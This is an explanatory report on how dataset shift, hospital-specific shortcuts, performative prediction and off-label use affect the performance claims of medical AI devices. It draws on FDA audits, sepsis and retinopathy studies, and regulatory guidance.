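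The pandemic also changed how likely some diseases were in patients with a given set of symptoms. Suppose that, before it, 30 of every 100 patients with a fever and a fast pulse had bacterial sepsis. If 200 patients then arrive with the same symptoms from COVID-19 and no bacterial sepsis, the share falls to 30 in 300, or 10%. A model that uses only temperature and pulse will still assign them all a 30% risk.

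Something like this seems to have happened at one American hospital. *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare* reports that daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% while true cases declined, and that the hospital stopped using the algorithm. The rise in alerts alone would not have proved that the model was failing. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* notes that the University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020. Many patients that spring really were very ill, and the paper points out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are stretched.

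The type of shift depends on which inputs the model received. If they had included a COVID-19 test result, the new patients' data would have been a new kind of input, and the meaning of the old inputs might not have changed.

### Cues peculiar to one hospital

A model learns whatever helps it predict the outcome in its training data, including signs of where an image came from. If one hospital has sicker patients, the model can predict better by recognising that hospital's images, but this shortcut doesn't help at a hospital that wasn't in the training data.

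Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gave the classic demonstration in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions: Mount Sinai Hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai but only 1.2% of those from the NIH. A neural network correctly identified which of the three institutions an X-ray came from for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each of these two hospitals.

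Pneumonia was so much more common in the Mount Sinai X-rays that a program that flagged all of them and no others would catch 91% of the pneumonia in the two collections and wrongly flag only 20% of the X-rays without pneumonia. In the researchers' test data, sorting X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on a mixture of new X-rays from the two hospitals, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays and 0.733 on the NIH ones when tested separately. The combined score is higher than either because many of its comparisons pair patients from different hospitals, and the network can rank most such pairs correctly by recognising the hospital.

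Zech and colleagues then tested the explanation directly. They built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while varying how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network did better on new X-rays from those hospitals than one trained on equal rates, but it did not do better on X-rays from Indiana. Since the researchers changed only the division of cases, this is good evidence that the network was using the hospital's identity to predict pneumonia.

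Newer models have not removed the problem. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that developers adapt to particular tasks. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, 2025) examined ten pathology foundation models. For each image, they found the 50 images that the model represented most similarly, then counted how many showed the same cancer type and how many came from the same medical centre. Images of the same cancer type outnumbered images from the same centre in only one model, and only slightly.

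The errors followed the same pattern. When a simple classifier built on one of the models chose the wrong cancer type, the closest of the misleading images came from the patient's own medical centre more than 95% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

PathoROB, a larger benchmark described by the Berlin institute BIFOLD, appeared in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. It covers 20 models and 34 medical centres. HealthCapital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI* reports that the researchers could use every model to identify which centre most of the images came from.

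However, a model can contain information about the hospital without that information affecting its answers. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) argues that proving a model relies on such a cue requires a stronger test, such as manipulating the cue or breaking its link with the outcome. The experiment with engineered pneumonia rates meets that standard.

In *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026) studied 460 liver examinations from three MRI scanners. The share of patients with cirrhosis, the most advanced scarring, was 38%, 61% and 52% on the three scanners. Every model representation they tested contained information about the scanner, but the amount of this information did not predict how well a model worked on a new scanner.

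Their audit also found a processing error that had blanked out the liver in 115 of the 460 examinations. Because of this error, one model's AUC for cirrhosis on the third scanner was 0.171 when its training data included no patients from that scanner, meaning it ranked most pairs of patients backwards. The AUC was 0.726 when the training data included other patients from that scanner, and testing on a mixture of all three scanners had hidden the error.

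Removing information about the hospital to prevent shortcuts can also remove information about the disease. Dockès and colleagues found a similar problem with age. They trained models on 90,000 participants in the UK Biobank health study to predict who smoked, and removing the effect of age from the data made the predictions worse in every comparison. Pritha and colleagues found that standard methods for making scanners' data more alike did not remove the scanner signal. Testing a model on whole hospitals or scanners excluded from training makes shortcuts much easier to detect, though it does not remove them.

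### When acting on the output changes the outcome

A model can also cause a dataset shift by being useful. Suppose a warning system flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate without help. Staff treat all 100 and prevent half of the deteriorations. Only 30 patients then deteriorate, so the system looks less accurate in the records, where 30% of the warnings came true instead of the expected 60%.

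An accurate model can still lead a hospital to harm patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, and decides to treat those with the longest predicted survival. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so the hospital stops treating them, even though their tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

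A hypothetical example shows how the harm can stay hidden. Half of a hospital's patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. When the hospital treats everyone, 60% of the first group and 50% of the second survive for six months, and the model's AUC is 0.55. The hospital then stops treating the second group, and their survival falls to 30%. The AUC rises to 0.65 because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart, so the model appears to have improved even though 20 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours die within six months.

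van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen even in a very simple setting, with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and one treatment. They also show that a model whose predicted risks match the observed outcomes both before and after its introduction has changed nothing, and so was no use for deciding on treatment. Monitoring accuracy therefore cannot, by itself, show whether such a model helps patients.

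Retraining can make the problem worse. After a successful warning system has been used for a year, the records contain many high-risk patients who did well because they were treated. A new model trained on those records may rate such patients as low-risk. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) calls this error performative bias.

Screening software such as IDx-DR is less exposed to this problem, because its result cannot change whether the patient has retinopathy that day. But its American label covers only people who have not already been diagnosed with retinopathy. Once a clinic has found and referred most of its existing cases, those patients leave the intended-use population, and the remaining cases will be fewer and more recent. This can change both the prevalence and the severity of disease among the patients the software tests next.

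### Which claims can reweighting correct?

If the old test included the right kinds of patients in the wrong proportions, a manufacturer may be able to correct the claim by counting some patients more heavily than others. The weight for each test patient is

*w* = *P*_new(*x*, *y*) / *P*_old(*x*, *y*)

The performance expected at the new hospital is a weighted average of the old test results. Each result's weight is how common its combination of input and outcome is at the new hospital, divided by how common it was in the test.

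The two factorisations make the weights easier to find. In a covariate shift, *P*(*Y* | *X*) cancels because it is the same in the numerator and denominator, which leaves *P*_new(*x*) / *P*_old(*x*). The manufacturer can estimate this ratio from the new hospital's inputs without knowing who has the disease. In a prevalence shift, *P*(*X* | *Y*) cancels and leaves *P*_new(*y*) / *P*_old(*y*), so the only new information the manufacturer needs is the new prevalence.

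In a concept shift, neither factor cancels. The manufacturer would need outcome data from the new hospital, and with enough data it could test the software there directly.

| Shift | Can reweighting correct the claim? | What the manufacturer must assume or know |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Yes | Each input means the same as before; the new mix of inputs |
| Prevalence shift | Yes, for predictive values; sensitivity and specificity need no correction | Disease and health look the same as before; the new prevalence |
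| Different severity or more atypical cases | Sometimes | The test recorded severity or type; sensitivity within each group is unchanged; the new mix |
| New scanner or laboratory method | Not if the test data lack it | Measurements of the same patients on both devices might allow a conversion |
| Different pattern of missing data | Sometimes | Recorded facts fully explain why data are missing |
| New rival disease, grading scale or treatment practice | No | New outcome data, and for treatment effects a suitable comparison of patients treated differently |

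In the earlier example, suppose the trial included 200 patients with the disease, and the program found 171 of the 180 typical cases and 14 of the 20 atypical ones. Matching the hospital where half of cases are atypical means weighting each typical patient by 0.50/0.90, or about 0.56, and each atypical patient by 0.50/0.10, or 5. The weighted number of cases found is then 95 + 70 = 165 out of 200, which is the correct 82.5%.

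The correction widens the margin of error from a little under 4 percentage points to about 10, because half of the result now depends on 20 people. The same problem would be severe for IDx-DR at a clinic where half of the patients were Asian, because each of the 12 Asian participants in the trial would need a weight of about 34.

Reweighting fails for patients who were absent from the test. Their *P*_old is zero, so there are no results from them to weight. Dockès and colleagues give the example of a heart-failure dataset that contains only men, which reweighting cannot make representative of women. For reweighting to work, every kind of patient at the new hospital must have some chance of appearing in the test data, a requirement known as the overlap condition.

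If the trial in the example had included no atypical patients, the software's sensitivity for them could be anything from 0% to 100%, so its overall sensitivity at the second hospital could be anywhere from 47.5% to 97.5%. A manufacturer could narrow that range only with new data or an argument that the software should work similarly on both groups. It would face the same difficulty if atypical patients had taken part but nobody had recorded which ones they were.

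Correcting for the wrong kind of shift can also do harm. A new scanner may push a model's outputs upwards much as a real rise in disease would. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) warn in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that correcting for prevalence can badly distort a model's predicted risks if the real cause is a covariate shift. A hospital therefore has to know which kind of shift it has, and it may not be able to tell from the outputs alone.

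### On the label without the claim, and off it with the claim

A performance claim can fail for patients the label covers, and it can hold for patients outside the label. In the example, the label covers all the atypical patients, but sensitivity at the second hospital falls short of the promised 85%. A new blood analyser or a new disease with similar symptoms could also make the claim fail while the label still applies, unless the label rules out that change.

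A performance claim can also hold for patients whom the label leaves out. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, note that many shifts are harmless, partly because developers build models to ignore certain changes in the input. For example, the American label for IDx-DR excludes people already diagnosed with retinopathy, but the software analyses only the photographs, so the diagnosis itself cannot affect its answer. If treatment has not altered the retina and the damage resembles that in the trial, the software should detect it about as often as it did in the trial.

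Changes in patients or hospitals can break a performance claim because a label mostly describes individual patients and the conditions in which a clinic tests them, while a figure such as 92.5% describes a whole group.

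## How well was the labelled population tested, and does performance hold at new sites?

A performance figure can support a claim about the whole labelled population only if the test included enough of the right patients at enough sites. For most AI devices sold in the United States, nobody outside the company and the FDA can check whether the test did. The FDA publishes summaries of most of its device authorisations, but researchers who searched them for basic facts about testing found most of those facts missing.

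### What the public record contains

The most detailed audit, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025), covers 691 AI devices that the FDA authorised between September 1995 and July 2023. Only 127 of the device summaries (18.4%) stated how many sites took part in testing, and the median among those was four.

Summaries for 323 devices (46.7%) gave a sample size, with a median of 300. If 24% of the people in a study of that size had the disease, as in the IDx-DR trial, the study would include 72 cases. A measured sensitivity of 87% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way.

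Only 31 summaries (4.5%) described the participants' demographics. Sixty (8.7%) gave separate results for at least one patient group, usually by sex or age. Seventeen of these covered race or ethnicity, and one covered skin tone, which can affect the accuracy of pulse oximeters. By comparison, the IDx-DR trial was unusually thorough, with ten sites, 819 analysed participants and published figures on race.

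The record is thin partly because US rules often do not require a new clinical study. The FDA cleared 668 of the 691 devices through the 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The earlier device may have had little clinical testing.

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) covers 903 devices authorised up to August 2024. According to the FDA's documents, 505 of them (55.9%) had a clinical performance study and 218 (24.1%) did not. The documents had no information on this for the other 180.

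Few of the studies were prospective. In each of these two audits, the documents described prospective testing for 53 devices. A prospective study enrols patients and then tests the device on them, while a retrospective study runs the device on stored images or records. Prospective studies show more about real use because staff must operate the device on whoever arrives, including patients whose images turn out blurred.

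Two newer audits cover more devices in less detail. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to read 1,227 FDA decision summaries. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) searched a public registry for clinical trials.

| | Lin and colleagues | Windecker and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Abulibdeh and colleagues |
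|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | 691 | 903 | 1,227 | 1,357 |
| Authorised up to | July 2023 | August 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
| Prospective testing | 53 (7.7%) | 53 (5.9%) | About 10% | 30 in the registry (2.2%) |
| Sites | 127 (18.4%) gave a number | Not reported | More than one site: up from 20% to over 50% | Not reported |
| Results by patient group | 60 (8.7%) | Sex: 145 (16.1%); age: 117 (13.0%) | Not reported | 9 of 34 registered trials |

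Many devices appear in all four audits, so the figures are not independent. The audits also count publications differently. Lin and colleagues found at least one peer-reviewed paper for 272 devices (39.4%), while Abulibdeh and colleagues found papers for 12 (0.9%) because they counted only publications from registered trials. Percentages can also mislead when their denominators differ. The six randomised trials that Lin and colleagues found make up 1.6% of the devices with a stated study design, but 0.9% of all 691.

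Some gaps matter less than they seem to. Only 166 of the 691 summaries (24.0%) gave a sensitivity, but some of these products are scanners that use AI to improve their images, and sensitivity to a disease is not an obvious measure for them. A summary may also omit tests that the company carried out and showed to the FDA, although a hospital deciding whether to buy the device still cannot see that evidence. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that missing public evidence does not prove poor oversight.

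Reporting has improved in some ways. Li and colleagues found that the share of summaries that mention testing at more than one site has risen from 20% to over 50%. They used a language model to identify these mentions, and its answers matched those of human readers for 90% of a 78-device sample. Lin and colleagues found that 19.3% of devices cleared from 2021 onwards had results by patient group, compared with 2.5% of earlier ones. The share with prospective testing has stayed near 10%.

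Almost none of this testing measures whether patients end up healthier. Of the 1,357 devices in the latest audit, 34 had a registered trial, and three had a trial whose main outcome was a measure such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the 34 trials.

The trials also left out patients whom doctors may later want to test. Nearly all excluded children, and 42% of the cardiovascular trials excluded pregnant women. These exclusions do no harm if the label repeats them, as the American label for IDx-DR does for pregnancy. Otherwise, the label covers people on whom nobody has tested the device.

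### What the FDA wants manufacturers to show

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices would fill many of these gaps, but it was still a draft in October 2026. MedTech Dive reported that the agency had put it on its lower-priority list for the 2026 fiscal year, to be finalised if resources allowed. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is now among the agency's top priorities for the following 12 months. The final version will still contain only non-binding recommendations.

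The FDA recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the development data, and that manufacturers keep the test data away from the people building the model. It considers a single test site generally inadequate and suggests that at least three geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate. Manufacturers that rely on foreign data should explain how the patients and medical practice compare with those in the United States.

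Manufacturers should also report results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, clinical site, equipment and, where it matters, the user's skill level. Each group should include a reasonable number of patients, but it need not be large enough for a formal statistical test unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about that group.

The FDA also suggests, but does not require, a model card, a short standard summary of what a model does and how well it works. The card can list the intended users, compatible equipment, test results and patients excluded from testing. It can also describe known circumstances in which the device's input will not match the data used to develop and test it. That description would come close to a written boundary for the performance claim.

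In the guidance's fictional example, a program screens electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) for "Disease X". Its makers trained it on patients from two hospital networks and tested it on 25,000 patients from five health systems. The example has tables of results for each health system and each of four recording devices, far more detail than most real summaries contain.

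Even in this model submission, the label is broader than the test. The study excluded people with pacemakers, but the indication covers patients over 22 and does not mention pacemakers. The exclusion appears only in the description of the study.

The study also included only people who had a heart ultrasound within 30 days of the recording. Doctors usually order one because they suspect a problem, so these patients probably had more heart disease than people in a screening program would. In the example, 20% of the study patients have Disease X, and the FDA assumes the same prevalence in the intended-use population. With the stated sensitivity of 84% and specificity of 83%, about 55% of positive results are correct. If only 5% of the people screened had the disease, about 21% of positive results would be correct.

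Even a sample of 25,000 patients can include too few people from small groups to estimate sensitivity precisely. Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders make up 0.3% of the fictional sample, or 75 people. If 20% of them have the disease, the reported sensitivity of 83.6% for this group is based on 15 cases, and its 95% confidence interval would run from about 59% to 95%.

The number of sites limits a claim in a similar way. Suppose a company tests a device at four hospitals, with so many patients at each that chance errors are negligible, and finds sensitivities of 82%, 86%, 88% and 92%. The average is 87%. To predict the sensitivity at one more hospital of the same kind, a statistician could use

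*m* ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*k*)

Here *m* is the average, *s* is the standard deviation between hospitals (about 4.2 points), *k* is the number of hospitals, and *t* is a multiplier that grows as *k* shrinks. With four hospitals, *t* is 3.18 and the margin is about 15 points, so sensitivity at the next hospital could plausibly be from 72% to 100%. With the same spread, the margin would be 21 points for three hospitals and 9 points for 20.

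Testing more patients at the same four hospitals would not narrow that range, because the uncertainty comes from differences between hospitals. Testing at three sites, as the FDA suggests, can therefore reveal that a device works at only one hospital, but it cannot show how much performance varies across hundreds of hospitals. The formula also assumes that the tested hospitals are a random sample, which they rarely are.

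### Tests at new hospitals and clinics

An external validation tests a finished model on patients from sites that did not supply its training data. In the 2018 pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, a network trained on data from two hospitals scored an AUC of 0.931 at those hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Performance was significantly lower at outside hospitals in three of the study's five comparisons.

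The network was a research model, not a commercial product, so its main effect has been on how researchers test. In its draft guidance, the FDA now warns of the same problem, that models can learn features specific to certain scanners or clinical sites. It advises testing at sites that supplied no training data, which would expose a model that relies on such features.

The early Epic Sepsis Model is the best-known failure of a system in routine use. Its developer had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model in hospitalized patients* (Wong et al., 2021) reported an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, as Yang and colleagues recount.

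The Michigan team also found that the model would have alerted staff to 18% of all hospitalised patients while missing 67% of those with sepsis, according to Abulibdeh and colleagues. About 7% of the hospitalisations involved sepsis, so roughly one in eight of the patients flagged by the model had it.

Epic has since updated the model, and the new version has done much better. A prospective study at several centres, published in February 2026, found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. These fell only slightly when the researchers left out predictions made after staff had begun to act, defined as the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

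The new results show that a sepsis model can perform well at more than one centre. The hospitals and study methods changed along with the software, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the new software. The number of alerts staff receive depends on the score at which a hospital sets the alarm, so it cannot be determined from an AUC alone.

Google tried out software that detects diabetic retinopathy at clinics in Thailand. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Beede and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics. In the first six months, the software rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs as too poor to grade. Some clinics could not darken the room where nurses took photographs, and slow internet connections delayed results. Patients without a usable photograph might have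 to travel to a specialist.

That study did not measure the software's accuracy, but Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) later did, following 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites in Thailand's national screening programme. The software had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4% for sight-threatening retinopathy. Accuracy was therefore high in the same country where the clinics had struggled to use the software.

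When software rejects some pictures, the usual measures can overstate its benefit. Suppose software finds 90% of cases when it gives an answer, but gives no answer for 21 of every 100 patients with the disease. It finds only 71 of the 100 at the first visit. A study that leaves out patients without a result would still report a sensitivity of 90%, so readers also need to know how many patients the software could not assess.

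### Which hospitals and results reach the public

External validations do not show how often performance holds at a new hospital, because neither the hospitals nor the published results are a random sample. To take part, a hospital usually needs digital records, research staff and a reliable way to establish who had the disease. Abulibdeh and colleagues found that most of the registered trials took place at single academic centres or in well-resourced health systems. This leaves performance in rural clinics and community hospitals largely unknown.

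Sponsors may also be slow to publish disappointing results. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 registered trials, and only 12 of the 34 had posted results. Some of the other 22 may be unfinished, so the missing results are weak evidence that sponsors are hiding failures.

Academic researchers may have the opposite incentive, because the failure of a famous product makes a more striking paper than an uneventful success. Suppose 100 hospitals test a model and it performs as promised at 80 of them, so the true failure rate is 20%. If hospitals publish half of the failures but only a tenth of the successes, readers will see ten failures and eight successes, a failure rate of 56%. If those publication rates are reversed, readers will see two failures and 40 successes, a failure rate of 5%.

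Researchers could reduce this problem by listing every site before testing begins and then publishing the result for each one. The tables of results by clinical site that the FDA recommends would help for the same reason, although the manufacturer would still choose the sites.

Published results also go out of date when a model is updated. The 2021 findings from Michigan describe a version of the sepsis model that Epic has since updated, and the 2026 findings may not apply to the next version. A hospital needs to know which version a study tested as well as where the study took place.

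### Different patients or different practice?

When performance falls at a new hospital, the cause may be how staff use the software, how they record information or how researchers define the disease, although people often attribute it to differences in the patients. The right response depends on the cause, since a hospital can change its camera or workflow much more easily than its patients.

Changing the definition of a condition can lower a model's measured performance even when the patients, alerts and treatment stay the same. Suppose a hospital counts 100 patients as having sepsis, and a model raised an alert for 80 of them, for a sensitivity of 80%. If a researcher then adopts a broader definition that adds 60 milder cases, 20 of which had an alert, the sensitivity falls to 100 out of 160, or 62.5%.

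This makes the drop from 0.76–0.83 to 0.63 for the early Epic model hard to interpret. The figures come from separate studies, which could have differed in how they defined sepsis, which predictions they counted and which patients they included. The Michigan result is good evidence that the model worked poorly there, but the size of the drop does not measure how different Michigan's patients were.

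The problem is greater when researchers judge a system by its agreement with local doctors. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments, and Abulibdeh and colleagues cite studies in which it agreed with clinical decisions in 33% of cases in Denmark and 12% of gastric cancer cases in China. Doctors in different countries follow different guidelines and have access to different drugs. Low agreement shows that the system did not fit local practice, but it does not show whether the system's advice was worse for patients.

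The Thai clinics are a clearer case, because their slow connections and rooms that staff could not darken would cause trouble even if the patients' eyes were exactly like those in the training data. In the pneumonia study, by contrast, the patients, the equipment and the rate of disease all differed between hospitals. The researchers could isolate one cause, the link between hospital and disease, only because they deliberately varied it.

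With enough data, researchers can estimate how much each cause contributes to a drop in performance. Suppose a model's sensitivity falls from 90% at the old hospital to 75% at the new one. Researchers could first reweight the old results to match the severity of disease at the new hospital. If that gives 85%, the difference in severity accounts for 5 of the 15 points. They could then recalculate the new hospital's result using the old hospital's definition of the disease. If that gives 82%, the change in definition accounts for 7 points. The remaining 3 points could come from equipment, workflow, unmeasured differences between patients or chance.

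This division is approximate, because the causes can interact and the result can depend on the order of the steps. It also requires that the old study recorded severity and that the new hospital has enough information to apply both definitions. Most FDA summaries do not even describe the participants' demographics, so outsiders could rarely attempt the division.

### Did clinicians already suspect the disease?

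External validation can miss a model's reliance on signs that doctors already suspect sepsis, such as an order for a lactate test. If doctors at the new hospital respond to suspected sepsis in the same way, the model will also do well there. It could pass tests at ten hospitals and still be of little use for patients whose doctors don't yet suspect sepsis.

Yang and colleagues therefore argue that before a hospital uses a model, developers should establish whether the information its performance depends on exists when staff most need help, and whether anyone has tested the model under the conditions in which the hospital will use it.

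They distinguish this problem from data leakage, in which a model is tested with information that would not have been available at the time of the prediction, such as a discharge code written days later. A lactate order is already in the record when the model makes its prediction, so a check for leakage would not flag it, even though the order reflects a doctor's suspicion.

Deleting test orders from the model's inputs may not solve the problem, because a worried nurse may also measure a patient's blood pressure more often, and the extra readings carry the same signal. Suspicion can also affect the recorded outcome. If researchers date the start of sepsis by the first dose of antibiotics, the model is partly predicting what the doctor will do.

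Yang and colleagues propose that developers first specify the stage of care at which clinicians will use the model, then trace where each important input comes from. If a model is meant to work before anyone suspects a disease, developers should choose an observable sign of suspicion in advance, such as a note in the record or an order for a relevant test. They should then measure performance using only predictions made before that sign, and repeat the analysis with other plausible signs.

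The choice of sign matters because a sign can misrepresent when, or whether, staff suspected a problem. A doctor may worry for hours before writing a note, and a hospital may routinely order blood cultures for patients nobody is worried about. A diagnosis code may appear days after the first suspicion, so a model that raises an alert before the code appears may still be flagging a problem staff already suspected.

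A company needs stronger evidence if it claims that its model recognises a patient's decline before staff do. Yang and colleagues suggest asking independent reviewers to read the record as it stood at successive times, without seeing the model's output or what happened later. In their example, reviewers assess a patient three days after pancreatic surgery using only the observations and test results available by 06:00.

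Suppose the reviewers see no clear decline at 06:00 but agree that one is recognisable at noon. The model raises an alert at 14:00, and staff first order a scan at 20:00. The alert counts as recognition of an existing decline, six hours before the staff's first recorded response. An alert at 05:00 would have counted as a prediction of a future decline. An alert at 09:00 could not be classified as either, because the decline became recognisable at some unknown time between 06:00 and noon.

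The paper presents an argument and a method but no new patient data. The reviews would take a lot of expert time, and a recorded sign of suspicion only approximates when a doctor first became concerned. The less demanding analysis, which excludes predictions made after a test order, is practical for many hospitals. It also showed a clear difference between the two Epic models, as only the updated version did well on predictions made before staff had begun to act.

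A hospital can also run a model on its own live data without showing staff the output. This would show whether test results arrive in time and how often inputs are missing, but not whether patients benefit, because that depends on what staff do with the alerts.

The description of the intended-use population should include whether clinicians already suspect the disease. A model tested mainly on patients whom doctors had begun to investigate may be useful for deciding which of them need urgent treatment. But a hospital that uses it to find patients whose disease nobody suspects yet is applying it to a different group, even if the disease, age range and type of ward match the label.

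## What happens when clinicians use the software outside its label?

Clinicians may generally use a medical device off-label, but the law restricts how far its manufacturer can encourage this. The software will usually still return an answer, even if nobody has tested it on that kind of patient or for that purpose. Whether off-label use helps or harms patients depends on how well the software works in such cases and whether anyone would notice a wrong answer.

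### Why the law treats clinicians and manufacturers differently

In the United States, the FDA controls which devices reach the market, while the states regulate the practice of medicine. A doctor therefore needs no new approval to use an unmodified device off-label when treating a patient (Davis, 2024, *Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*). The doctor still has a duty to understand the product and base the decision on sound evidence. An injured patient can sue for negligence or lack of informed consent.

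Federal law does not expressly prohibit companies from promoting off-label uses, but the FDA treats such promotion as evidence of misbranding, which is a crime. Companies may still give hospitals and insurers truthful information about how a product affects outcomes beyond its approved indication.

Australia has similar rules. Companies there face criminal and civil penalties for advertising an off-label use, even if only health professionals see the advertisement. The Therapeutic Goods Administration lets a company provide non-promotional information about such a use when a treating clinician asks for it, but may treat unsolicited information as advertising.

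In Britain, the MHRA's *Off-label use of a medical device* advises clinicians to follow the manufacturer's instructions and warns that they depart from those instructions at their own risk. If no suitable device exists, it advises them to document a risk assessment, take precautions and review the assessment periodically.

| | United States | Great Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-label use by a clinician | Allowed as the practice of medicine | At the user's own risk | The treating clinician's decision |
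| Telling the patient | No appellate court had required it by 2021 | Required, with a note in the patient's record | Required |
| Promotion by the manufacturer | Evidence of misbranding | Outside the scope of the MHRA's guidance | Criminal and civil penalties |

There is good reason to treat clinicians and manufacturers differently. Only the clinician can weigh one patient's circumstances, including the lack of a better option. The manufacturer earns more when hospitals use its product more widely, and if it could freely advertise untested uses, it would have little reason to test more than the easiest one.

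### A different patient

The best-studied example is the use of IDx-DR in patients younger than 22, the minimum age on its American label. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of 164 people aged 8 to 21 at a diabetes centre in Baltimore. At least one author was affiliated with Digital Diagnostics, the software's maker.

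One group took the IDx-DR test during a clinic visit. The other received a referral to an optometrist or ophthalmologist and an explanation of why the examination mattered. Within six months, all 81 people in the software group and 22% of the referral group had completed an eye examination. The study design explains part of this gap, because the software group had the examination on the day they enrolled, but that convenience is also the main reason to use the software.

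The software flagged 25 of the 81. As a safeguard, a retina specialist also reviewed every image. Measured against that review, the software had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 78.9%, which implies ten true cases and 15 false alarms. With only ten cases, the data are compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 69%.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers found a sensitivity of 85.7% and a specificity of 79.3% in young people, compared with 87.2% and 90.7% in the adult trial. The software detected disease about as well in young people as in adults, but it raised false alarms in about twice the share of healthy patients. The reflective surface of younger retinas is again a likely cause. False alarms on this scale aren't inevitable. *CHILDSTAR*, a study of 1,274 people aged 3 to 26 in Bangladesh, found that a different program, Cybersight AI, had a specificity of 98.9%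 for disease that needed referral.

Some hospitals have moved from research to routine use. In *An Integral Part of Management*, Cincinnati Children's describes using IDx-DR in its paediatric diabetes clinic since November 2023. Ophthalmologists reread the images at first, but stopped after hundreds of successful results.

The hospital's total of more than 700 images may be less evidence than it sounds. The software uses four photographs of each patient, so if the total counts individual photographs, they came from about 175 children. Wolf and colleagues cite retinopathy rates of 4% to 15% in young people, which would mean that only about 7 to 26 of those children had the disease.

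Other software has often transferred less well. In *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, Laborie, Lee and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 studies that ran AI designed for adults on children's scans without adapting it, and performance was worse in all but two. The review is evidence about how software transfers rather than what clinicians do, because some of the programs were research models with no label.

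| Software | Measure | Adults | Children or young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR (retinopathy) | Sensitivity | 87.2% | 85.7% |
| IDx-DR (retinopathy) | Specificity | 90.7% | 79.3% |
| MONAI (lung nodules) | Sensitivity | 95.5% | 53.1% |
| FlyerScan (lung nodules) | Sensitivity | 83.9% | 68.4% |
| Commercial chest X-ray program | Accuracy | 97–99% | 87.5% |
| AI-Thyroid (thyroid nodules) | AUC | 0.922–0.938 | 0.913–0.929 |

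The lung-nodule programs probably did worse because the children's nodules were about half as wide as the adults' (5.4 mm on average, compared with 11.0 mm). Across the review, results were worst in children aged two or under. The commercial chest X-ray program had an AUC of at least 0.97 for each problem it looked for in children, but at its standard adult threshold it detected half of the collapsed lungs in children aged two or under. A threshold chosen for children raised that to only 60%.

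### A different task or a different role

Clinicians can also use software off-label on a patient the label covers. The FDA's *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022) is a letter to healthcare providers about software that looks for a blockage in one of the brain's large arteries, a common cause of stroke. Developers may have designed and tested a program for only some of these arteries. A doctor who relies on it to check the others is using it for a different task, like a doctor who uses IDx-DR to look for glaucoma.

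The letter also covers using the output for diagnosis instead of triage. The software is for triage, which means it flags suspicious scans so that a radiologist can read them sooner. The radiologist still reads all the other scans. Information from real-world use suggested that some providers did not know this, and the FDA warned that relying on the software for diagnosis could lead to injury or death.

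Suppose the software misses 10 of 100 blockages. If a hospital uses it for triage, those 10 scans wait in the normal queue until a radiologist reads them. If doctors instead assume that a scan without a flag is clear, the 10 patients may go untreated. The patients, the scans and the error rate are the same in both cases, but each missed blockage is much more likely to lead to harm in the second.

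The software's role can change gradually, even if no one decides to change it. Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, gives the example of Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke, which only notifies doctors of suspected strokes. If its alerts usually prove correct, doctors may begin to treat them as diagnoses. That habit could become standard practice without anyone studying whether it is safe. Kim presents this as a risk, not as something researchers have observed.

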